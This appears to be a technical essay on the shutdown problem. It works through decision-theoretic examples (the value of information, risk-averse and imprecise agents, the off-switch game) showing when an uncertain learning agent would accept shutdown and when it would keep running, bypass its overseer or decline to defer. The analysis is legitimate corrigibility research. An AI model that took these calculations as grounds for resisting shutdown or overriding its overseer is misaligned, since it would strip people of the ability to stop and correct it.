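# When an uncertain agent that expects to learn should accept being shut down

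## The choice a learning agent faces when told to stop

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that pursues its goals competently but stops when the people in charge of it tell it to. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, framed it as a small formal model of a wider property, which they call corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs its safety measures when they break (or at least reports the breakage), and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it later. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the shutdown button that earlier work had assumed and asks how an agent responds to a request to stop. A request is the more useful form to study when the agent learns from what people tell it.

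The usual explanation for why an agent would avoid shutdown is that it maximises expected reward and collects none after it stops. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent can better achieve almost any goal if it keeps operating. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This argument applies to an agent that already knows how to fetch coffee. An agent that is still learning whether its actions do any good has a further reason to keep running, because shutdown ends the learning. That reason can be strong even when the agent expects its next action to do slightly more harm than good.

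### Belief, reward and time

An agent here is a learner that chooses its actions to maximise expected total reward. Reward is a number that measures how good one period's outcome is, and expected reward is the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The overseer is the person who can order the agent to shut down.

The agent assigns probabilities to how good its actions are and updates them by Bayes' rule when it receives evidence. Under the standard definition, which Neth (2025) gives in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the agent's new probability for A after learning E is its old probability for A and E together, divided by its old probability for E. The calculation is easier with odds. Suppose an agent thinks a machine is good with probability 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and an inspection passes 80 percent of good machines and 40 percent of bad ones. A pass is twice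 as likely from a good machine as from a bad one, so it doubles the odds to 18 to 1, a probability of about 0.95. A failure is a third as likely from a good machine as from a bad one (20 percent against 60), so it cuts the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

The agent in this example expects a pass 76 percent of the time. Weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, the two new probabilities average 0.9, the same as before. With any evidence, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule can expect its belief to change, but not to shift in its favour on average. Learning is therefore useful to the agent only if it would act differently depending on what it learns.

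The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 after one period, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. A reward of 1 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in their classic survey *Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the discount factor as an interest rate, as the probability of living another step, or as a trick to keep an infinite sum finite. The second interpretation matters most for shutdown. Murphy (2024), in a later overview also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that a discount factor of 0.9 fits an agent that sees a one-in-ten chance of the interaction ending at each step, and so expects to last about ten steps.

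An agent's horizon is how far ahead rewards count for it, which may be limited by a deadline, by discounting or by the chance that something will end the agent. Kaelbling and colleagues show how the best choice depends on the horizon, using an environment in which the agent chooses once among three paths. If only the next five steps count, the first path is best, since the paths are worth 6, 0 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no deadline, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward takes the third. At the other extreme, an agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next reward, and Murphy calls it completely myopic.

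### Ways of responding to the overseer

Suppose the overseer orders shutdown, a permanent stop after which the agent neither acts nor learns. The agent can accept shutdown and stop, or it can continue, acting on its own judgement while keeping the freedom to stop later.

Deferring and listening both use the overseer's judgement. An agent that defers lets the overseer decide and must follow the decision. An agent that listens observes the same decision and updates its belief, but stays free to ignore the order. An observer can't distinguish the two as long as the overseer's orders match what the agent would have done anyway. But if the overseer says stop and the agent, having taken the order into account, still expects to do better by running, an agent that defers will stop, while one that only listens will keep running.

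The overseer may instead ask for a pause, after which someone may restart the agent. A pause delays the agent's learning, while shutdown ends it.

### The running example

An agent operates a machine that is either good or bad. (The machine could also be the agent itself, if it is unsure whether its own work helps.) A good machine earns +1 every period it runs, and a bad one earns −10. The agent believes with probability 0.9 that the machine is good. Running the machine for one period reveals which it is. The shutdown payoff, the value the agent assigns to shutdown, is 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The overseer has just ordered shutdown.

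The expected reward of the next period is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so a myopic agent, which considers only that period, would stop.

Looking further ahead does not help an agent that cannot act on what it learns. Suppose that if the agent declines to stop now, it must run the machine forever, whatever the first period reveals. A good machine is worth 10, by the sum given earlier, and a bad one −100. The expected value of running the machine is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent accepts it.

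The calculation changes if the agent can stop after bad news. If the machine is good, the agent keeps running it and still collects 10. If the machine is bad, the agent loses only 10, because it stops after the first period. Running the machine is now worth 9 − 1 = 8, so the agent seems to lose 8 by being shut down.

| | Run for ever | Run one period, stop if bad | Shut down now |
|---|---|---|---|
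| Good machine (probability 0.9) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bad machine (probability 0.1) | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Expected total reward | −1 | 8 | 0 |

The payoff of 8 depends on the agent both learning and being able to act on what it learns. Suppose the agent can stop whenever it likes but never sees the rewards, so its belief stays at 0.9. Every period then has the same expected reward as the first, −0.1, and the best the agent can do is stop at once for a payoff of 0. Learning is also worth nothing if the agent finds out the truth but has to keep running regardless.

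The sum also splits by time. The first period contributes −0.1. From the second period on, the agent runs the machine only if it is good, which has probability 0.9. A good machine is worth 10 from that point, or 9 after one period's discount, so the later periods contribute 8.1. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, analyze almost the same case, with a safe option that has a fixed payoff and a risky one that a single try reveals to be good or bad. They treat the try as an investment. In the running example, the agent takes an expected loss of 0.1 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.9 in every later one, nine times the initial loss. Only a very impatient agent would turn that down. The Gittins index measures the same advantage as the constant payoff per period that would make the agent just willing to retire.

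These calculations don't depend on any conflict between the agent's interests and the overseer's. If the rewards measure good and harm as the overseer would count them, the agent expects the order to leave the overseer worse off by 8 too. It is also not obvious that the overseer should have given the order. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes the agent's obedience from the human's vigilance, and defines a vigilant human as one who requests shutdown whenever the expected utility of letting the agent proceed is negative. Here that expected utility is −0.1 if the agent proceeds for only one period, but 8 if it proceeds with the freedom to stop. An overseer who shares the agent's belief and trusts it to stop would therefore leave it on. The order makes sense if the overseer knows something the agent does not, or doubts that the agent would stop.

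### Uncertainty as a reason to defer and as a reason to go on

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose making machines uncertain about their objectives to keep them from resisting shutdown. In their off-switch game, a robot chooses once whether to act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The robot wants what is good for the human but is unsure what that is, so it gains by leaving the choice to someone who knows better. The researchers conclude that machines with an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives are safer.

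In the running example, uncertainty instead gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. If a single machine known to earn −0.1 in every period replaces the good and bad machines, the agent accepts shutdown. If the uncertainty returns and the expected reward of the next period stays the same, the agent prefers to run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note the general reason, which is that an agent can replace its uncertainty about rewards with their average and behave exactly as before only if it cannot learn more about them.

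The two results are consistent. Both rest on the principle, proved by the statistician I. J. Good, that free information never makes a well-functioning decision-maker expect to do worse. They differ in the source of the information. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source, so the robot learns by giving way. In the running example, the agent learns about the machine's quality from its operation, so it learns nothing if it gives way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself whether to act.

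Soares and colleagues had doubted the remedy a year earlier. They imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and leave it to work out what that involves. The agent is uncertain, and would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. They expect it to resist if anyone tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The agent is uncertain about the wrong question, so further learning would only make it better at the wrong task. This problem is more basic than the one in the running example, where the agent is right about what counts as good and lacks only a fact about the machine. Even so, the agent in the running example has a reason to go on. The question is when an uncertain agent that expects to learn should still stop on command, and how the answer depends on its belief, its horizon, and what the overseer knows.

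### What the figure of 8 assumes

The agent must be able to stop itself, which requires having a switch within reach, reading the bad news correctly and acting on it promptly. If it let a bad machine run for one period too long, the loss would rise from 10 to 19, and the value of running would fall from 8 to 7.1. Neth argues that exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would plausibly assign some probability to its own updating going wrong, in which case it could not count on the full value of 8.

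The example also assumes that harm ends when the machine stops. A bad machine does 10 units of damage in its one period and none afterwards. A lot of real damage continues after its cause is gone, and being free to stop after a bad first period protects much less against that kind of damage.

The least natural assumption so far is that the command carries no information. The agent's belief stays at 0.9 after the order, as it would if lightning had struck the switch. A person who orders shutdown has reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build their model around that difference. Thorstad likewise argues, about requests in general, that a human who intervenes gives a credible signal that continuing may end very badly, and that an agent that takes the signal seriously may come to want shutdown for itself. How far an order should move the agent's belief from 0.9 depends on the command's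 error rate, which is the probability that the overseer orders shutdown even though continuing would be good.

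## What information is worth, and to whom

A shutdown order, an inspection report and the rewards from the machine's first period are all signals about the machine. An agent that could wait for any of these before choosing needs a way to value them. The value of information is the gain in expected reward from seeing a signal before choosing. Good's 1967 theorem shows that this value is never negative for a free signal.

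Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the philosopher Janina Hosiasson, who published the central result in 1931, before Good proved it. Pettigrew notes that Frank Ramsey also knew the result but never published it.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent must pick one action from a fixed list. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of action a given the agent's present belief (utility here is the same thing as reward). A signal will give exactly one of several possible reports. Write p(E) for the probability of report E, and EU(a | E) for the expected utility of a once the agent has updated on E. An agent that chooses now gets the largest EU(a). An agent that waits gets the largest EU(a | E) for whichever report arrives. Good's theorem compares the two:

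Σ p(E) · maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ maxₐ EU(a), where the sum runs over all the possible reports.

For the proof, let b be the action the agent would choose now. After any report E, the best action is at least as good as b, so maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ EU(b | E). Multiplying both sides by p(E) and summing over the reports makes the right-hand side the average of b's updated expected utilities. That average is EU(b), the most the agent can get by choosing now. As Bradley and Steele (2016) explain in *Can free evidence be bad?*, waiting earns an average of maximums, which is never smaller than the maximum of averages earned by choosing now.

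The inequality is strict if some report with positive probability would make another action better than b. If b stays best whatever the report, the two sides are equal and the signal is worth nothing.

A simplified version of the running example shows both cases. Suppose the agent must choose once and for all between shutting down and running the machine forever. Running is worth 10 if the machine is good and −100 if it is bad, or −1 on average, so the agent shuts down. Now suppose it can first use, for free, the earlier inspection, which passes 80 percent of good machines and 40 percent of bad ones. After a pass, running is worth about 4.2 on average, so the agent runs the machine. After a failure, it shuts down. A pass has probability 0.76, so the inspection is worth 0.76 × 4.2, or about 3.2.

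Running forever is worthwhile only if the odds that the machine is good are better than 10 to 1, because a bad machine loses ten times what a good one earns. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 and a lax inspection passes 80 percent of good machines and 75 percent of bad ones. A pass would raise the odds to only 9.6 to 1, so the agent would shut down whatever the result, and the inspection is worth nothing to it. The same inspection is worth a little to an agent that starts at 9.5 to 1, because a pass would raise its odds to about 10.1 to 1 and it would keep running.

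The value of information depends as much on the agent's other options as on its belief. Suppose the agent can also try the machine for one period and stop if it proves bad. Even if the machine fails the better inspection, the odds are still 3 to 1 that it is good, so the trial is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. The agent will therefore run the trial whatever the inspector reports, and the inspection, which was worth 3.2 without the trial option, is now worth 0.

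None of this guarantees that learning turns out well. Pettigrew describes someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so they stay in. If they learn truthfully that it will not rain, the average for going out rises to 10, so they go out. If the day is windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have got by staying in without the information. The theorem covers only what an agent can expect beforehand, when the chance of good guidance outweighs the chance of bad.

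Pettigrew also explains the gain as the result of adding an option, which is to do one thing if the news is good and another if it is bad. If that option is already available, looking first adds nothing. In the running example, a machine with a fuse that cut it off after a bad first period would give the agent its 8 even if the agent never saw a reward. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, think the correct general advice is to make the act depend on the answer to a question, and to look only when looking is a way of doing that.

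### What the proof takes for granted

Getting the signal must involve no loss. Otherwise, the agent subtracts the loss from the gain and looks only if something remains. In the running example, a perfect inspection with no loss would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, since the agent would run every good machine and no bad one. The trial yields the same knowledge but is worth only 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, because with probability 0.1 the agent loses 10 in finding out.

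The theorem also requires that learning leave the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Bradley and Steele give the example of a friend who offers to reveal the end of the novel you are reading, which is free but spoils the book. When the agent has an overseer, changes to its options are the greater worry. The theorem applies to an agent that listens to the overseer and keeps all its options, but an agent that defers gives one up. Neth uses this difference to show that a robot can value a human's opinion without being willing to defer to it. Even asking can change the options, because an overseer might take a question as a sign of trouble and cut the power, removing a choice the agent had before it asked.

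A related assumption is that the agent's choices are independent of the state of the world. Evidential decision theory drops this assumption because it treats an agent's choice as evidence about the world, and Pettigrew notes that the theorem then fails.

The possible reports must form a partition, meaning exactly one of them is true in every possible situation. Pettigrew shows what can go wrong otherwise, using a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. Each statement is true when made, but both are true if the handkerchief is teal. Suppose an agent is offered a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before hearing the owner, the agent values the gamble at −1/3 and declines it. Updating on either statement raises the probability of teal to one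 half, so the agent will take the gamble whatever it hears. It can therefore foresee that listening to the owner will lose it a third of a unit on average.

The mistake is to update on the words alone. The owner says "teal or ochre" only when the handkerchief is ochre. An agent that updates on the fact that the owner said this will decline the gamble when it hears those words, take it otherwise, and gain a third of a unit on average. Pettigrew reports a general result by Miriam Schoenfield that the best plan is to update on having received the evidence, which in cases without a partition can differ from updating on the evidence itself. Likewise, an agent that is ordered to stop should update on the fact that this overseer gave the order, which means considering the circumstances in which the overseer would give it.

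A partition is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Kevin Dorst and colleagues found the exact condition, which they call Total Trust. It requires that, for any quantity and any threshold, if the agent supposes that its later estimate of the quantity will be at least the threshold, its current estimate on that supposition is also at least the threshold. Whether rational agents always meet a condition of this kind is disputed. Das, in *The Value of Biased Information*, argues that two plausible views about evidence and updating allow for rational but biased inquiries, in which free evidence can do harm.

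The last two premises concern the agent. It must maximise expected utility, and it must be certain that it will update by conditionalization, which is the use of Bayes' rule described earlier. If either premise fails, the agent may have to turn down free information.

In the theorem, the value of information depends on the beliefs of the agent that will make the choice. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good himself showed in 1974 that the argument fails when one person is deciding whether another should learn more. Suppose the overseer thinks the machine is good with probability 0.7, the agent thinks 0.9, and both agree on how reliable the 80-and-40-percent inspection is. Without the inspection, the machine shuts down and everyone gets 0. With it, the agent will run the machine for ever after a pass. The overseer thinks the probability that the machine is good and passes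 is 0.56, and the probability that it is bad and passes is 0.12, so to the overseer the inspection is worth 5.6 − 12 = −6.4. The agent values it at 3.2. An overseer can therefore have a sound reason to keep free information from an agent that reasons perfectly, if the overseer thinks the agent started from the wrong belief.

### When one signal beats another for everybody

A signal's worth depends on the agent's belief and options, so two agents may rank the same two signals differently. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when this cannot happen. One signal is more informative than another if the second is a noisy copy of the first, meaning that someone who saw only the first signal's result could produce the second by a random procedure whose chances depend only on that result. Blackwell proved that every decision-maker, whatever their belief and utilities, then expects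 to do at least as well with the first signal as with the second. He also proved the converse, that if every decision-maker expects to do at least as well with the first, the second must be a noisy copy of it.

One half of this is easy to see, because anyone who has the first signal can add the noise themselves and act exactly as they would have on the second, so having the first cannot leave them worse off. Hosiasson had already proved a special case, in which one signal reveals everything the other does and possibly more. In Pettigrew's illustration, learning the temperature in Baltimore and Boston is worth at least as much as learning it in Baltimore alone.

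The table shows how much four inspections are worth to two agents that must make a single choice between running forever and shutting down. Without an inspection, the less confident agent would shut down and the more confident one would run, which it values at 4.5.

| Inspection | Good machines that pass | Bad machines that pass | Worth to an agent at 0.9 | Worth to an agent at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
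| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9 | 5 |
| Standard | 80% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Standard, with one result in ten misreported | 74% | 42% | 2.46 | 0.43 |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 3.5 | 0 |

The perfect inspection beats the others for both agents, and the standard one beats its misreported copy, as Blackwell's theorem requires. The theorem does not rank the standard and strict inspections, because neither is a noisy copy of the other. The agent at 0.9 won't run without more evidence, and a pass from the strict inspector is strong evidence for running. The agent at 0.95 would run anyway, so an inspection helps it only if a failure would make it stop. The strict inspector fails half of all good machines, so a failure is too weak as evidence to change that agent's decision, and the inspection is worth nothing to it.

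An overseer's command also fits in this ordering. If the overseer sometimes errs, and the errors depend only on whether the machine is good, the command is a noisy copy of the truth, which Neth calls a garbled signal. The overseer can stop a good machine or fail to stop a bad one, and reducing either error without increasing the other makes the command better for every agent. If the overseer stops fewer good machines but misses more bad ones, some agents will gain and others will lose.

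### Agents that turn free information down

Some rivals to expected utility theory can recommend staying ignorant. The best-known case concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer $1,000 for certain to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of $2,000, an 89 percent chance of $1,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2,000 to an 11 percent chance of $1,000. No assignment of utilities to money makes both preferences consistent with maximising expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, that permits both.

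*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) sets out the calculation. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the improvement from each step up to the next better outcome, weighted by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(x) = x, the total is ordinary expected utility. Using r(x) = x² instead gives less weight to improvements and more to the worst case, so an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 rather than 5.

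Suppose an agent with r(x) = x² must choose between running the machine for ever and shutting down, and believes with probability 0.9 that the machine is good. Someone offers it a free inspection a little better than the standard one, which passes 80 percent of good machines and 30 percent of bad ones. To an agent that maximises expected utility this is worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 4.2. The risk-weighted figures are:

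- Running without looking is worth −100 + 0.9² × 110 = −10.9, so an agent that does not look will shut down and get 0.
- After a pass the probability of a good machine is 0.96, and running is worth −100 + 0.96² × 110, or about 1.4. The agent will run.
- After a failure the agent will shut down.
- Seen from beforehand, looking therefore means a 3 percent chance of −100, a 25 percent chance of 0 and a 72 percent chance of 10. That is worth −100 + 0.97² × 100 + 0.72² × 10, or about −0.7.

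The agent expects to do better by shutting down without an inspection, and it would give up as much as 0.7 to avoid one, because it disagrees with the choice it would make afterward. After a pass, the agent gives a good machine nearly twelve times the weight of a bad one, which is enough to make it run, since running requires only ten times. Before the inspection, it gives a true pass less than nine times the weight of a false one, so it does not want its later self to run because of a pass. Buchak's diagnosis in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) fits this case: the risk of misleading evidence, here a pass for a bad machine, can outweigh the gain from evidence that guides the agent well.

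An agent with too little evidence to settle on one probability may hold a set of them. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such agents may also pay to avoid free evidence, and Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, likewise argue that ignoring information can leave them better off, even when it is relevant. Bradley and Steele give an example with ten black and ten white marbles, split in unknown proportions between two urns that hold ten each. A fair coin selects an urn, and a bet on the marble drawn from it wins 3 if black and loses 1 if white. Before the agent learns which urn was selected, the probability of black is exactly one half and the bet is worth 1. Once it learns this, whichever urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by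 its lowest expected utility, a rule known as gamma-maximin, will then refuse the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it will pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

In Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, the agent still maximizes expected utility and has precise probabilities, but it doubts that it will update correctly. For example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know. She now thinks that if the first toss lands heads, the second will land heads with probability 2/3, so a small bet on heads that wins or loses 1 would be worth 1/3. But she suspects that she might overreact to the first toss and take a larger bet that wins 2 or loses 10, which is worth −2 by her present beliefs. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, seeing the first toss is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε. This is negative when ε exceeds 1/7, in which case Ann should choose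 without looking.

Ann only has to think she might make the mistake, even if she never does. Neth finds this doubt reasonable, since people commit such fallacies, and strokes and drugs impair reasoning. Artificial agents have the same reason for doubt because they cannot count on updating exactly. In the paper on the off-switch game, Neth adds that even a good approximation is not enough, since for any positive probability of updating incorrectly, there is some decision in which the agent should refuse information.

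### Whether refusing is a defect

Many decision theorists draw the opposite conclusion from such cases. They take it as common sense that an agent should accept free information before acting, and they count it against a theory if it advises otherwise. Peter Wakker argued this in 1988, after proving that any theory that breaks the independence axiom of expected utility will sometimes have an agent reject free information. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein made a similar complaint about theories that allow ambiguity aversion. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld observed that the only decision theory they know of that never permits paying to avoid free data is the Bayesian theory with a single, well-behaved probability function.

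The risk-avoiding agent shows what these critics mean. If it learned that the machine had passed, it would prefer running to shutting down. If it learned that the machine had failed, it would shut down, so a plan to run only after a pass would have the same result as a plan to shut down regardless. Yet before looking, the agent prefers the plan to shut down regardless. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that if an agent would prefer an option whatever it learned, it should prefer that option before learning anything.

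Buchak considers the refusal of information a serious drawback of the theory, but still maintains in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to two critics, that agents who follow the theory are rational. As a fallback, Buchak had also suggested that such agents may have practical reason to avoid evidence but still have an epistemic duty to gather it. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this fallback fails, because if it is rational to weigh risks in Buchak's way, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone who cares only about having accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the theory.

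Two approaches soften the result. An agent that can commit itself to a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice, could read the inspection report and shut down regardless, so looking would never harm it. Bradley and Steele instead prefer a different decision rule for imprecise probabilities, which rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every probability function in the set. Under this rule, an agent is allowed to pay to avoid free evidence but never has to.

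Neth replies that the critics can't use expected utility theory to fault other theories for requiring agents to refuse information, since it requires the same of an agent like Ann. This answers the unqualified claim that rational agents always look. But the theories are not equally open to the objection, because an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to refuse evidence it is certain to handle correctly, while Buchak's rule and gamma-maximin can require refusal even then.

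The dispute is of limited help to a designer. A machine can have a disposition even if that disposition is proved irrational, and Neth points out that people may want artificial agents to share their own caution about risk and ambiguity. How such an agent responds to an overseer then depends on what it would do without information.

If left alone, the agent at 0.95 in the table will run the machine for ever, which it values at 4.5. An overseer offers an opinion exactly as reliable as the standard inspection, and the agent is free to ignore it. If the agent uses the opinion correctly, its expected total rises to 5.6. If it misuses the opinion, running when it should stop and stopping when it should run, the total falls to −1.1. When the agent puts the probability of this mistake above about 16 percent, it does better not to ask, and the machine keeps running.

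The same doubt also weakens the reason to keep running in order to learn. The agent in the running example values its one-period trial at 8. If it reads the result backwards, it will stop a good machine after one period or run a bad one forever. If the probability of that mistake is ε, the trial is worth 8 − 17.1ε, so the agent accepts shutdown without a trial once ε exceeds about 47 percent. Risk aversion also lowers the trial's value, but by less here. With r(x) = x², the value falls from 8 to 6.2. The agent that refused a free inspection would still choose the trial, because the trial never passes a bad machine and the agent can lose no more than 10 by running it.

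In these examples, as the agent's doubt about its own learning grows, the overseer's opinion becomes worthless to it well before the trial does, because the opinion was worth much less to begin with. The order could reverse with a better informed overseer or a trial that revealed less. Doubt can lead an agent to refuse the trial and stop, but it can also lead an agent to keep running without asking the overseer. An overseer therefore cannot count on an agent's distrust of its own learning to make it easier to shut down.

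## Why uncertainty favours deferring in a single decision

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows when an agent would rather let its overseer decide whether to shut it down than disable its off switch.

### The game

The agent has one action in mind, which is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, while the agent has only a belief about it. The agent wants what is good for the overseer, so U is its own reward too. It moves first and has three options:

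- It can act at once and bypass the overseer, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting. The overseer then lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the agent off, for a payoff of 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the overseer lets an action worth U go ahead. Deferring then has an expected payoff of E[π(U)U]. An agent that decided alone would take the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

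Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

The agent gains by deferring if Δ is positive, which requires the overseer's choice to depend on U. If the overseer decides by tossing a coin, for example, the action goes ahead with the same probability p whatever it is worth. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the agent could get by deciding alone.

### The theorem for an overseer who never errs

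In this game, a rational overseer allows the action when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. By Theorem 1, Δ is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

For the proof, let G be the agent's expected gain from cases where U is positive, and L its expected loss from cases where U is negative, with all other cases counted as zero in each average. Then E[U] = G − L. A rational overseer allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative, so deferring earns G. Acting at once earns G − L, which is worse by L, and switching off earns 0, which is worse by G. The incentive to defer is therefore the smaller of G and L, which is never negative and is positive if U could fall on either side of zero.

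The running example becomes an off-switch game if the machine can run for only one period. Then G = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and L = 0.1 × 10 = 1. The agent would switch off and get 0 if it decided alone. It expects 0.9 if it defers to an overseer who knows whether the machine is good.

The theorem holds however confident the agent is, but a confident agent has little to gain from deferring. If it is certain that the action is good, L is 0 and it is indifferent between deferring and acting. Any chance that the overseer will decide wrongly then makes it prefer to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of that, so the car would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

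### The theorem for an overseer who sometimes errs

To model an ordinary adult, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They set π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone the overseer is. As β approaches 0 the overseer becomes rational, and as it grows without limit the decision becomes a coin toss. Theorem 2 covers this rule and other smooth ones, provided that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

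Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

A correction is a decision by the overseer that goes against what the agent would have done alone. If μ is positive, the agent would have acted, so the overseer corrects it by switching it off. If μ is negative, the overseer corrects it by letting the action go ahead. The slope π′(U) is the rate at which the probability of approval increases with U.

The proof uses a standard identity for a normally distributed U with mean μ and variance σ², which is that E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)] for a smooth function f. Setting f = π shows that deferring is worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, the agent's alternative is to act without deferring, which is worth μ, so deferring gains it σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the overseer switches it off. If μ is negative, the alternative is not to act, which is worth 0, so deferring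 gains it σ²E[π′] − |μ|E[π], where E[π] is the probability that the overseer corrects the agent by letting it act.

The second term is what the agent would lose if it were overruled at random as often as the overseer overrules it, since each random correction loses |μ| on average. The first term is the gain from the overseer's corrections not being random. It is large when approval depends strongly on U and U may be far from the agent's estimate. If approval does not depend on U, or the agent is certain of U, the first term is zero and deferring can only reduce the expected value.

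The table gives rounded values for an agent whose belief about U has a mean of 10. The overseer estimates U with a normally distributed error and approves if the estimate is positive. If the overseer makes no error, the probability of approval jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and E[π′] is the density of the agent's belief at that point.

| Standard deviation of the agent's belief | Standard deviation of the overseer's error | σ² E[π′] | \|μ\| Pr(correction) | Δ |
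|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 40 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.8 | 4.0 | −3.3 |

The less certain agent defers even when the overseer's errors are larger than the agent's own uncertainty. The more certain agent defers to a perfect overseer but bypasses one that makes errors.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer, but the customer did best when the robot was exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule implied. The loss from too much uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from, because a robot that gives its information too little weight is bad at picking an action to propose.

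### The hotel example

Neth uses an example of Stuart Russell's to examine the effect of errors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Rob could instead ask Alice and be bound by her answer. She would approve with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring is worth 18.

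Now suppose the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90 percent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking is still better, but only by 0.5. This gain comes from the 10 percent chance that Alice would not want the hotel, in which case asking avoids an average loss of 5.

A gain this small disappears if Alice is wrong even occasionally. Let ε be the probability that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers. Deferring is then worth 0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. If ε is more than about 1.2 percent, this is less than the 40 Rob expects from booking without asking, so he should just book. In the first version, deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask unless Alice is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time.

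With errors of this kind, the highest error rate at which an agent will defer is the smaller of G and L, divided by G + L. In the one-period version of the running example, this is 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent. An agent that is nearly indifferent between acting and stopping will defer to someone only slightly better than a coin toss. But Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident agent will refuse to defer.

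Errors can also have sources other than Alice's judgement. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth doubts that designers could solve this problem by building Rob to ignore these possibilities, because an assistant with such an unrealistic picture of people would be bad at many of the tasks they want it to do.

### Deferring binds the agent and listening does not

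Suppose Alice's answer is wrong 2 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 39.7, so Rob would rather book without asking, which is worth 40. Rob could also ask Alice but stay free to book whatever she says. If she says no, the probability that she would like the hotel falls from 90 percent to about 16 percent. Booking is still worth about 2.8, because a wanted booking gains 45 on average and an unwanted one loses only 5. Rob will therefore book whatever Alice says, so listening is also worth exactly 40.

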